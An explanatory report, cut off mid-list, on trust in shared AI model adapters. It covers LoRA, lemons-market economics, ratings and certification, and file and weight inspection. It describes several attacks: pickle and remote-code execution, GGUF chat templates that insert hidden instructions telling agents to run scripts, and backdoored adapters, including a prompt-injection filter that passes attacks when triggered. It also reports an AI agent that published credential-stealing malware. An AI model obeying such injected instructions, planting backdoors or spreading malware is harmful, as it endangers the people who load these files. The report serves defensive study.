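# Trust in shared AI model adapters: what ratings, curation and certification can and cannot do

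## How model adapters are made, shared and chosen

A model adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes how a trained AI model behaves when a program loads the two together. Hobbyists, researchers and companies make adapters to give a model a new skill, drawing style or tone of voice. They publish them on open platforms called model hubs, where anyone can download them, usually for free. The user is then running a stranger's modification, and the file contains millions of numbers with no readable explanation of what they do. Users therefore have to judge an adapter by its publisher's name, its number of likes, a badge or the platform's rules. It is far from clear that any of these can keep such a market safe.

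These models are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Training a large model from scratch costs far more than most people can afford, so they start from a base model, one whose developer has made the weights public. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen are base models for text, and Black Forest Labs' Flux is one for images. Fine-tuning means continuing the training on a smaller set of examples, such as legal letters or one illustrator's drawings, to adapt the weights to a new task. The simplest form of fine-tuning changes every weight and produces a new file as large as the base model's.

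### Low-rank adaptation

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the commonest way to avoid that second copy. Most of a model's weights sit in large rectangular tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA freezes each matrix W and trains two thin ones beside it, whose product is the change:

new weights = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The person training the adapter chooses r, which is called the rank. B normally starts as all zeros, so the adapted model begins identical to the base model. The product BA has the same shape as W and can change every entry in it, but only in patterns that r columns and r rows can express. The method assumes that a small r is enough for a new task.

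A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, B and A hold 65,536 numbers each, or 131,072 together, which is 1/128 as many as the original matrix. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, each with seven weight matrices of differing sizes. A rank-16 adapter for all of them has about 42 million numbers, compared with 8 billion in the model. At four bytes per number, the adapter file takes up 160 MiB.

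Kliukovkin (2026), in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, took a census of 7,051 public LoRA adapters for seven widely used base models on 24 November 2026. The median rank was 16, and three quarters of the adapters changed all seven matrices in a layer. The median file for an 8-billion-weight base model was 160 MiB, which takes minutes to download on a home internet connection. Making an adapter takes little more effort. In an example from *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), switching on LoRA with PEFT, a common software library, adds two commands to an ordinary training script.

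A program can use the finished file in two ways. It can add BA to W once, after which the model runs at its normal speed and the adapter is no longer separate. Or it can leave W unchanged and compute the adapter's contribution separately, which takes some extra arithmetic for every word but lets many adapters share one copy of the base model at the same time. Publishers also upload models with the adapter already merged in. These look like any other complete model, and only someone who knows the right base model and subtracts its weights can see what changed.

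### The hubs and their publishers

The largest hub is Hugging Face, which the chip maker Nvidia agreed to buy in September 2026. It had more than 18 million users by then, according to Taha (2026), in *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal*. In late October, Hugging Face's own listing, *Models*, showed 3,192,960 public models. The total had grown from 2.43 million at the start of the year to 2.96 million seven months later, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese news article on the platform's summer report. That is roughly 75,000 new models a month, far more than any staff of reviewers could try.

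Companies no longer supply most of the models people download from Hugging Face. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analyzed the platform's full download history and found that industry's share fell from about 70% before 2022 to 37% in 2025, while the share of unaffiliated individuals rose from 17% to 39%. Some intermediaries convert other people's models into more convenient formats, and three such groups accounted for over 22% of downloads of recent models. So even users who want a well-known model unaltered often get it from a third party.

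Ten authors contributed 32% of the adapters in Kliukovkin's census, though the count includes duplicates and successive snapshots of a single training run. Because an adapter works properly only with the base model it was trained on, the market clusters around a few model families. Of the new fine-tunes and adapters of leading open language models tracked in *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), 69% in February 2026 were built on Qwen. Hugging Face's spring report on open source (2026) put the number of Qwen derivatives above 113,000. By December the number had passed 170,000, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026).

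Most adapters are free, and Hugging Face makes its money from subscriptions and computing rather than from selling models. Civitai, a hub mainly for image generation, let creators charge a virtual currency called Buzz for early access to a new model, which became free to everyone after a set period. A creator programme let them exchange the Buzz they earned for cash. On such a hub, popularity brings publishers income, so they have a direct interest in the popularity figures that other users see.

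### Finding and loading an adapter

Hugging Face lists each model with its name, task, size, date of last update, and counts of downloads and likes. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the records for 1.86 million models. Each record also includes a score that the site uses to rank trending models, and tags for details such as the licence, language and base model. The main text on a model's page is its model card, a description that about a third of models lack. Publishers write the card and set most of the tags, while the platform supplies the counts.

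To use an adapter, a person searches for a task or a base model, copies the name of a promising entry and gives it to a program such as PEFT. The program downloads the adapter's weights and a short configuration file that records the rank and the base model, then applies the weights to that model. Server software such as vLLM and SGLang can load and unload adapters while it runs, so one machine can offer hundreds of variants. Research on this step rarely covers security. Kliukovkin classified 62 systems for serving many variants of one model and found none that deals with admitting untrusted adapters.

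Users who choose adapters by name and tags will often pick one that doesn't work with their base model. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) reports a random sample of 80 adapters drawn from Hugging Face searches for two families of base model. Six passed a check that they would work with the base model the researchers had searched for. Of those that loaded, 66% targeted a different base model, and another 18% had weights so close to zero that they would change almost nothing. Many of the mismatched adapters work well on the model they were made for, so the result reflects the limits of search more than the skill or honesty of publishers. Compatibility is still the easiest property of an adapter to verify, because a program can read it from the file, while safety is much harder to determine that way.

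### How common adapters are

Nobody has an exact count of shared adapters. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025), a study of the safety and fairness risks of parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT), found 50,465 models on Hugging Face with both the PEFT tag and an adapter configuration file. Kliukovkin cites another research team's snapshot, which held 156,438 adapter repositories. By February 2026 the hub had "hundreds of thousands of LoRAs", according to *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026). The hub held roughly 2.5 million models that month, which suggests that about a tenth of them were adapters, perhaps considerably more. Counts that rely on the PEFT tag also miss image adapters filed under other software and adapters that publishers merged into the base model before uploading.

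Adapters make up a far higher share of the models derived from popular generative models. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) mapped some 63,000 models whose parent models are recorded. About half of those built on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early image model, used adapters, as did the great majority of those built on newer base models such as Flux and Llama 3. Audio models rarely used them.

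Downloads give a lower figure. Longpre and colleagues found that models made with LoRA and similar lightweight methods accounted for 0.7% of downloads up to 2022, 6.5% in 2024 and 8.8% in 2025. They could identify training methods only for the most downloaded models, which made up half of all downloads, and most adapters fall outside that group. Downloads are also a poor measure of use, since a service may download an adapter once and run it a million times. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026), one of the few sources on actual use, reports that 22.3% of requests to a commercial image-generation service used at least one LoRA adapter. Those requests involved only 874 different adapters.

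A platform that cannot check everything for safety might still check what people use, if downloads are concentrated enough. That looks feasible on paper for models as a whole, since 1.5% of repositories take 99.2% of downloads and 85.6% of models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, according to 华尔街见闻. For adapters the evidence conflicts. In the larger snapshot of 156,438 repositories, the top 10% took 94.2% of downloads. In Kliukovkin's census, which covers seven base models over 30 days, the top 10% took only 51% and the top 1% took 30%. If the census is nearer the truth, a hub that vetted its most popular 10% of adapters would leave about half of downloads unvetted. The two counts differ in period and coverage, and Kliukovkin warns against comparing them directly.

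### Four ways a shared modification can be bad

The simplest attack is to ship harmful code with the weights. Some older file formats, such as Python's pickle, can contain instructions that run as soon as a program opens the file. An adapter advertised as a drawing style could therefore steal passwords from the computer that loads it, without changing the model's behaviour. Newer formats such as safetensors prevent this by storing only numbers, though a repository may still include separate scripts that the user has to run.

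A backdoor is behaviour stored in the adapter's weights that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. For example, a programming adapter might write sound code for every customer except one, and add a security hole whenever that company's name appears. A virus scanner has no malicious program to find, and a user who tries the adapter on ordinary tasks will be satisfied with it.

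Fine-tuning can also make a model less safe without anyone intending it. A chat model refuses to help with, say, a poisoning because its developer trained it to, late in the process and with a limited set of examples. Fine-tuning then trains the model for a new goal, and unless the new data include refusals, nothing in that training reinforces the old ones. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on public collections of everyday instructions and answers that contained nothing harmful. Both models afterwards complied with more harmful requests than before. The loss of safety was smaller than when the researchers deliberately trained on harmful examples, and it may differ for other methods and for the models of 2026. A sharing platform can't detect this problem by investigating the publisher's identity or motives, because the publisher is honest and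 may never have thought to test for refusals.

Sometimes users choose a model because it can do harm. Uncensored models, which no longer refuse harmful requests, are openly labelled and popular. In late October 2026, Hugging Face's trending list included an uncensored version of a Qwen image model with 2.18 million downloads. These models work as described, and the people at risk are third parties who never visit the hub.

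A user choosing among adapters sees none of this directly and relies on trust signals, meaning anything visible before download that is supposed to indicate quality or safety. Ratings, such as likes, stars and reviews, come from other users. Curation is the platform's decision about what to admit, feature or remove. Certification is a third party's statement that an item, or the person or company behind it, meets a stated standard.

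## Why hidden quality can drive good adapters out

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained how bad goods can push good ones out of a market when buyers cannot tell them apart, which economists call adverse selection. His example was used cars, and Americans call a defective one a lemon. In his account, the market can shrink to nothing even when everyone is careful. Most adapters are free, unlike cars, so the argument has to change before it applies to a model hub.

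### The market for used cars

In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) imagined owners whose cars are spread evenly in quality from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and buyers value it at 1.5 times that. If everyone could see quality and buyers had enough money, every car would be sold. The average car has quality 1, so the average sale would create a gain of half a unit.

Now suppose that only the owners know the quality. Every car must then sell at the same price, p. Owners sell only if their car is worth less than p to them, so the cars on offer range from 0 to p and their average quality is p/2. To a buyer, the average car is worth

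1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p

which is less than the price, whatever the price is. At a price of 2, for instance, every owner would sell, but the average car would be worth only 1.5 to a buyer. If the price drops to 1.5, the owners of the best cars withdraw and the average car is worth 1.125. At 1.125 more owners withdraw, and buyers will pay about 0.84. Each round takes another quarter off the price, and no price above zero is low enough. Nothing sells, although for every single car there is a buyer who would pay more than the owner wants.

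Total collapse is an extreme case. *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for the Nobel prize that Akerlof shared, presents a version with only two qualities. Suppose buyers value a good car at 10 and a bad one at 4, and the owner of a good car wants at least 8. If a fifth of the cars are bad, the average car is worth 8.8 to a buyer and good cars stay on the market. If half are bad, the average is 7 and only bad cars are left. The good cars leave once the share of bad ones passes one third. A market of this kind can therefore contain some bad goods with little harm, and then lose all its good ones after a small further rise in the share of bad ones.

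Hidden quality also weakens the incentive to do good work. Buyers who can't see a car's quality judge it by the average, so a seller who improves one car mostly benefits the other sellers. The same goes for a publisher who spends a weekend checking whether an adapter has weakened the base model's refusals, because a stranger browsing the hub can't tell that adapter from any other unknown one.

### When the good is free

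A free adapter has no price that could fall, and its user pays in risk. Let u be what the user gains from a good adapter, compared with the best safe alternative, which is usually the unmodified base model. Let L be the loss from a bad one, and q the share of bad adapters among those the user might pick. The expected gain from trying one at random is

(1 − q)u − qL

which is positive only if

q < u/(u + L)

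Suppose a good adapter saves an hour of work, while a bad one steals passwords and the damage takes 200 hours to fix. Then u = 1, L = 200 and the threshold is 1/201, or about 0.5%. Even if 99 of every 100 adapters were good, this user would be better off not using one.

The threshold depends heavily on how much harm a bad adapter does. If it only wastes an hour, L = 1, and up to half of the adapters can be bad before trying them stops making sense. Most of the mismatched adapters that turn up in Hugging Face searches are of this kind. Users can tolerate many useless adapters on a hub but very few malicious ones, so a hub's overall failure rate is a poor guide to whether it is safe to use.

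L also differs between users. A hospital has far more to lose than a hobbyist making pictures at home, so its threshold is lower and it should leave first. In Akerlof's market, sellers of the best cars leave because the price no longer covers what the cars are worth to them. A publisher of a good adapter has no such reason to withdraw it, since uploading takes almost no money or effort and the publisher keeps a copy. The adapter can stay on the hub unused, but the reward for making it carefully disappears because the users who would have valued that care have left. Attackers are less affected by these departures, since a few careless victims may be enough for them.

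All this assumes that users know q, which is slow to learn from personal experience. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.5% of adapters are bad, a user would have to try about 600 picked at random, find nothing wrong with any of them, and be certain of noticing any fault.

The same arithmetic shows how many bad adapters a check must catch. Suppose 1% of adapters are bad and the check passes all the good ones. It must catch just over half of the bad ones to keep them below the 0.5% threshold among the adapters that pass. If 5% are bad, it must catch more than 90% of them. A mediocre check may therefore be enough on a hub with few bad adapters but close to useless on a hub with many.

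### What users can find out, and when

Whether a user would notice a defect in an adapter depends on the kind of defect. In 1970, the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, such as clothes, which a buyer can inspect before paying, from experience goods, such as wine, which a buyer can judge only after trying them. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added a third category, credence goods. Economists use that term in two ways. In one, buyers can tell whether their problem has gone away but not whether they needed what the expert sold them, as with car repairs. In the other, which is the one that matters for adapters, buyers can't judge the quality even after use, just as eating an egg doesn't reveal whether the hen was free to roam.

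An adapter can be all three kinds of good at once. Its base model and file format are search qualities, which a user can check before loading it. How well it draws is an experience quality, which a user can judge after generating a few images. Whether the file is malicious can be a credence quality, because a user whose passwords it steals may never connect the theft with the adapter.

A backdoor is a credence quality for nearly everyone, meaning that they can't detect it even after using the adapter. *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that adapters with a backdoor did their advertised task about as well as clean ones. Lost refusals are harder to classify. A developer who thinks to send the adapted model some harmful requests will notice within minutes that it no longer refuses them. Someone who only uses it to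 summarise contracts won't notice, and may find out when a customer asks it for something else.

Credence goods are harder to police than experience goods, and an experiment with 936 participants gives some idea of what helps. In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) had sellers diagnose a buyer's need and then supply either low or high quality, where low quality sometimes left the problem unsolved. They tested all 16 combinations of four conditions: whether sellers had to supply sufficient quality (liability), whether buyers could verify what they had received, whether buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, and whether sellers competed.

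Liability made the market work much better, while verification made little difference. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability sellers still often supplied too little. Letting buyers recognise past sellers barely helped, although it had helped in earlier experiments with experience goods by Steffen Huck and colleagues. Buyers in the 2011 experiment knew only their own history with a seller, so the result does not directly cover public ratings. They could also see whether their problem had been solved, which the user of a backdoored adapter cannot see.

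### Hidden quality and hidden carelessness

Adverse selection is easy to confuse with moral hazard. In health insurance, adverse selection means that people who expect to fall ill are the keenest to buy, so the problem is who takes part. Moral hazard is a problem of what people do when the insurer can't observe them, such as taking less care of themselves once they are insured.

Model hubs have both adverse selection and moral hazard. Adverse selection occurs when attackers join because nobody can recognise them. Moral hazard occurs when a publisher skips the refusal test because no user would notice, or when one with an excellent record stops checking updates. The two problems need different remedies, because keeping attackers off the platform does not stop honest people from cutting corners, and a penalty for cutting corners will not deter an attacker whom nobody can identify.

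Some bad adapters fit neither description, because the publisher is as ignorant as the user. Akerlof noted that trade survives in the car market if buyers and sellers share an uncertain estimate of each car's quality, because sellers who don't know which cars are best have no reason to keep them off the market. By the same reasoning, fine-tuning that accidentally weakens refusals lowers the average quality of adapters without driving the good ones out. Testing would help in this case even if every publisher were honest. Publishing such adapters becomes moral hazard once publishers know this can happen and could easily test for it but don't.

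The problem with uncensored models is harm to others, not hidden quality. Such harm also distorts the adoption rule for ordinary adapters. A company that bears only a tenth of a loss of 200, while its customers bear the rest, will accept up to one bad adapter in 21.

### Signals that separate good from bad

Publishers of good adapters would like to prove that theirs are good. Michael Spence, who shared the Nobel prize with Akerlof, showed when such proof can work. In his model, employers can see a job applicant's education but not their ability, and education is harder work for the less able. Suppose employers pay 2 to applicants with a certificate and 1 to everyone else. If earning the certificate takes effort equivalent to 0.5 in pay for an able applicant and 1.5 for a less able one, only the able will get it, and employers are right to trust it. If it takes 0.5 for everyone, everyone gets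 it and employers can't use it to identify able applicants. For a signal to work, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, its cost has to differ sufficiently between senders.

In this model, education teaches nothing useful. Able applicants get it only to distinguish themselves from less able ones, so a signal can be wasteful even when it identifies them correctly. The model also has an equilibrium in which employers ignore certificates, nobody gets one, and everyone earns the average wage.

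A well-written model card does not meet Spence's condition for a credible signal, because an attacker can produce one as easily as an honest publisher can. Releasing the training data and code comes closer. This takes an honest publisher little effort, while an attacker must either expose the tampering or release false records. But false records will go undetected unless someone retrains the adapter and compares the results.

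It is harder for a signal to separate honest uploaders from attackers on a hub than to separate applicants in Spence's job market, where both kinds of applicant gain the same amount from being believed. An extra thousand downloads bring an honest hobbyist some attention or a little Buzz, but they might bring an attacker a thousand sets of passwords. Suppose a signal is barely worth sending for the hobbyist and takes ten times as much effort or money for the attacker. If being believed is worth a hundred times as much to the attacker, the attacker will send it too.

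Akerlof listed several institutions that counter uncertainty about quality, including guarantees, brand names and licences. A guarantee on a car is a good signal because the maker of a bad car will pay for more repairs. A money-back guarantee on a free adapter is worth nothing, and most hobbyists could not afford to guarantee against damage the adapter caused. Brand names work better for adapters because a known publisher has a reputation to lose. Akerlof also warned that such institutions tend to concentrate power, and a hub where people trust only a few large companies would be an example.

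### An experiment on choosing between AI systems

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, tested how people choose when they can't see which AI systems are good. Each of 330 participants made ten decisions on whether a skin image showed cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan and ten on whether a hotel review was genuine. They could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. The researchers expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time. Participants earned 30 coins for each correct answer.

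Three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, depending on the group. The pool changed after every decision, so nobody could find a good system and stick with it. Some groups saw only the systems' names. Groups with partial disclosure also saw an accuracy score, which was high for every good system and for a third of the bad ones. One more group, with nine bad systems, had full disclosure. It also saw a data quality score, which identified the good system with certainty.

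The adoption rule also applies here, though the stakes are much lower. Compared with working alone, using a good system raises accuracy by 35 percentage points and using a bad one lowers it by 40. Delegating without knowing a system's quality therefore improves accuracy on average if fewer than 47% of the systems are bad. The table shows the accuracy expected from the design, followed by what participants did.

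| Bad systems in ten | Expected accuracy, delegating blindly | Expected accuracy, delegating to a high scorer | Decisions delegated, with or without scores | Extra coins per ten decisions from seeing scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 60% | 36 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 48% | 24 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 33% | 8 (not statistically significant) |

The scores helped people choose better systems but did not change how often people delegated. They cut the odds that a delegated decision went to a bad system by about 90% when three in ten systems were bad, 60% when six in ten were, and 55% when nine in ten were. The imperfect scores therefore led to about one more correct answer in every ten in the market with the fewest bad systems. They made very little difference in the market with the most, where three quarters of the high-scoring systems were bad.

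People also adjusted too little to the risk. When nine in ten systems were bad, they should never have delegated without full disclosure, but they did so a third of the time. People who saw no scores learned after every decision whether the answer had been right. After 30 rounds, they still overestimated the share of bad systems when it was low and underestimated it when it was high.

Full disclosure raised earnings by about 91 coins per ten decisions, compared with no disclosure. But when participants could see that a system was right 90% of the time, they still delegated only 57.7% of their decisions to it. This cost them 147 coins on average, nearly a fifth of what they would have earned by always delegating. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as explanations, but did not test which was responsible. Good information about adapters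 might likewise fail to bring back all the users who would benefit. The parallel is loose, though, because someone who rejects an adapter usually falls back on another model rather than their own judgement.

The experiment did not cover safety or deliberate deception. Its bad systems failed visibly most of the time, and each failure cost a few pence. A backdoored adapter works almost all the time, and its one failure may cause a large loss and go unnoticed. The simulated sellers also could not leave the market, improve a product or fake a score. If people misjudge a market where 30% or 90% of the systems fail visibly, they seem unlikely to do better at judging whether 0.1% or 1% are malicious, but the study did not test this.

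### Do users retreat to famous names?

If Akerlof's argument holds for model hubs, we would expect users to avoid unknown models and good ones to go unnoticed. Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026), in *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, found both patterns. By their count, 0.0015% of models account for 95% of downloads, which would be about 30 of the two million then on Hugging Face. In the family built on a small Qwen model, the two official versions received more than 80% of downloads.

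The researchers then tested more than 2,000 models from four families to see whether the popular ones deserved their popularity. In all four families they found "hidden gems", models outside the top 1% by downloads that were in the top 1% by performance and beat every popular model in the family. One little-used version of Llama 3.1 8B answered 96.0% of a set of school mathematics problems correctly, compared with 83.2% for the best popular version. In the Mistral 7B family, a hidden gem scored 80.7% on those problems, compared with 40.6% for the best popular version. Some of the gems may be less good than they look, since a model trained on questions like those in the test would also score well.

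Sticking with the official version is still sensible for someone who can't test. Most uploads were poor or broken. A model picked at random from the Llama family got 60% of a broad set of questions right, compared with 71% for the best official version, and the other three families showed the same pattern. The possible gain was also sometimes small. For general use, the best model in the larger Qwen family beat the official one by 0.8 percentage points, a gain so small that even a slight risk of getting a bad model is enough to deter a careful user.

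More than 90% of the gems had no documentation of the particular strength that set them apart. This looks like Spence's equilibrium without signals, in which publishers don't document because users don't look, though lack of time would produce the same result. Outsiders can at least discover how well a model performs with little testing. Kahana and colleagues gave every model in a family the same few questions, dropped all but the best 100 and used the remaining questions on those. With an average of 50 questions per model, the method typically found one of the top three. But 50 ordinary questions would be very unlikely to trigger a backdoor.

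Adapters fit the pattern less well. In Kliukovkin's census, their downloads were far less concentrated than those of models as a whole. Longpre and colleagues found that adapters' share of downloads grew, whereas adverse selection should shrink it. One reason may be that a LoRA is so easy to try that people are "more willing to try unendorsed assets" (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025, *LoRATK*). There is also little sign that makers of good models are giving up, since the hidden gems were all still available to download.

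The strong form of Akerlof's argument, in which trade stops, has therefore been wrong for adapters so far, though download figures can't show why. Users may be right that harmful adapters are rare, or that a drawing style in a safe file format can do them little damage. They may also be underestimating a risk they can't observe, as participants did when most of the AI systems were bad. In that case, good adapters keep their users, and the people who download bad ones are harmed. Small files and quick downloads make adapters easier to try, which encourages people to try more of them, but they don't reduce the loss if one is malicious. Someone who tries 50 adapters a year on a hub where one in 200 is malicious has a 22% chance of running at least one malicious adapter that year.

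## What inspection of an adapter can reveal

Most users can't judge an adapter themselves, but a hub or a security company could check its files for malicious programs and its weights for backdoors. Security companies have only a few years of experience with backdoored weights. They have decades of experience with malicious programs, yet such programs repeatedly got past Hugging Face's scanners in 2026.

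### Files that run code

The oldest danger is the pickle format, because a pickle file can run code when a program opens it. The file is a list of instructions for rebuilding a Python object, and one kind of instruction calls a function by name. The format does not restrict which function, so a file that is supposed to hold weights can start a program or open a network connection.

A safetensors file contains only a header and tables of numbers. The header gives the name, shape and position of each table. Düzgün (2026) points out in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that the loader rejects a file if the declared tables don't fill it exactly. An attacker therefore can't append a program to the end.

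This protects only the weights file. Models with an unusual design need Python code that the standard libraries lack, and publishers can put that code in the same repository. Transformers, Hugging Face's main library for loading models, runs it if the user turns on the trust_remote_code option. The publisher's code can then do whatever the user's own programs can do, including reading saved passwords. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a problem of model hubs in general, naming ModelScope and OpenCSG alongside Hugging Face.

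With the option off, none of the publisher's code should run. In June 2026 the company Pluto Security disclosed a flaw in Transformers that let code run anyway. An attacker could put a malicious entry in a model's configuration file, and an ordinary load would run it, even for organisations that had followed Hugging Face's security advice (SiliconANGLE, *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model*, 2026). The flaw affected versions 4.56.0 through 5.2.x (Tarre, *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code*, 2026). In July, *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) described three more flaws, in Hugging Face's library for image models, that also let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it.

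LoRA adapters should be easier to secure than whole models, because an ordinary adapter needs no code of its own. The library already has the code to add BA to W. A hub could accept adapters only as a safetensors file with a short configuration file, and reject any that came with pickles or scripts. This rule would barely restrict honest publishers, and nobody would have to decide whether a script was malicious. The configuration file would still need strict checking, as the Transformers flaw shows.

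### Hidden text in GGUF files

Many people who run language models on their own computers use GGUF, a format that packs everything a program needs to run the model into one file. GGUF files usually store the weights at lower precision, which can make a model 50–75% smaller, according to Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*. They also contain a chat template, a short script that turns the conversation into the exact text the model receives.

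A malicious template can insert an instruction into the conversation that the user never sees and the model can't reliably distinguish from a genuine one. The usual programs for running GGUF files confine the template, so it can't run commands on the computer directly. A model that only answers questions will give a bad answer, but one working as an agent with access to the command line may download and run a program.

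Pillar Security warned about this technique in June 2025, contacting Hugging Face and LM Studio, which makes a popular program for running local models. Both indicated that they did not consider it a direct vulnerability and left users to vet models, according to TechIntelPro's *Pillar Security Exposes Poisoned GGUF Templates Threat on Hugging Face*. Attackers were using the technique on Hugging Face by November 2026.

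Converting a model to GGUF at lower precision changes its weights slightly, and researchers have trained models that behave well at full precision and badly after conversion. Passing a test at full precision therefore doesn't show that the smaller copy will behave well, even if the person who converted it was honest.

### What the scanners missed

Hugging Face runs an antivirus program on uploaded files, together with Picklescan, which lists the functions a pickle file would call and compares them with known dangerous ones. It also uses scanners from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog. These tools work best against known attacks. In February 2025 ReversingLabs, another security company, reported two malicious models that had got through. Their publisher had compressed the pickle files in an unexpected way, which let them evade Picklescan, according to PointGuard AI's *Malicious ML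 Models Discovered on Hugging Face*.

Old-fashioned pickle attacks still worked a year later. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a 10.2 KB file that posed as a language model, though it was far smaller than any real one, and gave an attacker remote control of the computer that loaded it. People downloaded it 108 times in three days, while every scanner either reported "No issue" or had not yet examined it.

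The largest of the fake Qwen2 campaigns used custom code instead. Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories under seven accounts, most of them posing as small test versions of Qwen2, according to the Russian news report *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026). The most popular one had 28,412 downloads by 28 October and contained no model. Anyone who loaded it with trust_remote_code switched on got a program that used their graphics cards to mine cryptocurrency. The Protect AI and JFrog scanners checked for known malware and dangerous file formats, but did not detect what the Python code would do.

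Hugging Face and ModelScope deleted the accounts behind the first wave after complaints, but 19 new repositories from the same campaign appeared within days. Pluto estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000, which suggests far fewer working infections than downloads. Download counts can include automated requests and machines that never ran the code. The same caution applies to a fake copy of an OpenAI release, with a malicious loader script, that showed over 200,000 downloads when HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) exposed it in May.

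*An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) reports that in November JFrog caught an AI agent publishing malware on Hugging Face. A new account uploaded a fake Llama model that stole login details from any computer that loaded it. Fourteen seconds later, the agent tested it on its own machine and published its own access key and database password. Five hours after that, the account uploaded a second fake model. It contained no weights, so there was no pickle file to scan, and Hugging Face showed no warning. The platform disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no victims. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

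This case caused no harm, but the speed is worrying for anyone who relies on scanners. An attacker can upload a file, read the scan results and try again, and an agent can make a dozen such attempts in an afternoon.

Düzgün's scan for the malspark project, also in November, is the broadest search so far. It covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads in total. All five were advertised as uncensored. Three had a template that inserted a fake system instruction when the user's message contained a common phrase. The instruction ordered any agent with command-line access to download and run a script.

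The other two contained a Windows program after the weights, in a part of the file that GGUF loading software never reads. The program could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and take pictures with the webcam, but it was harmless unless something started it. The templates were clean when the account, Mir2k, uploaded the models. On 26 November, Mir2k replaced the templates with ones that made the model begin every answer with a command for the user to run. Anyone who pasted the command into a terminal would unpack and start the hidden program.

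ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) reports that antivirus and pickle scanners raised no alert on the live files. A check of the templates at upload would have found nothing wrong either, so a hub has to scan again after every change. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) compared the files' digital fingerprints and found that one of the malicious files was still available that day on Ollama, another site for sharing models.

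The scan included 226,310 repositories with GGUF files (Faisal, 2026, *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*), and the five that were malicious in ways Düzgün could detect made up about 0.002% of them. That is far below the 0.5% at which the careful user in the earlier example should give up on strangers' adapters. But users don't pick repositories at random, and someone looking for an uncensored model, or for a tiny Qwen2 to test a server with, ran a higher risk than average.

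### Backdoors in the weights

All these attacks used code, templates or spare bytes in a file, and none relied on a backdoor in the weights. Attackers may not need backdoors while simpler methods work. Some backdoors may also be in use without anyone having noticed.

Researchers have shown repeatedly that backdoored adapters are feasible. Liu, Zhong and colleagues found in *LoRATK* that an attacker could train a backdoor once and then merge it into many existing adapters without further training. The merged adapters kept the backdoor and remained good at their advertised tasks. An attacker could therefore take popular adapters, add the same hidden behaviour to each and republish them as improved versions.

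*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) compares clean and backdoored versions of an adapter that turns a small Qwen model into a security filter. The filter labels messages as harmless or as prompt injection, which is text designed to make an AI system disregard its instructions. Both versions labelled 95.7% of test messages correctly, so a user comparing their accuracy would see no difference. But when a reference to a particular internet standard came before the message, the backdoored filter passed all 60 attacks in the test as harmless, while the clean one passed one.

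### Measuring the weights

Running every adapter on a hub is slow, and the inspector doesn't know which trigger to try. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that avoids both problems by examining only the adapter's weights. They reason that a backdoor, which links one trigger to one response, is simple enough that it may need only a single strong pattern in the weights, whereas learning to solve mathematics problems or answer questions takes many weaker ones.

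The detector examines one layer of the model, the 21st. It takes the changes that the adapter makes to the four matrices used for attention, the operation that relates the words of a text to one another. Researchers call these four the query, key, value and output projections. Each change BA is a sum of at most r separate patterns, and a standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, gives the strength of each one. For each matrix the detector then computes five statistics:

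- the strength of the strongest pattern
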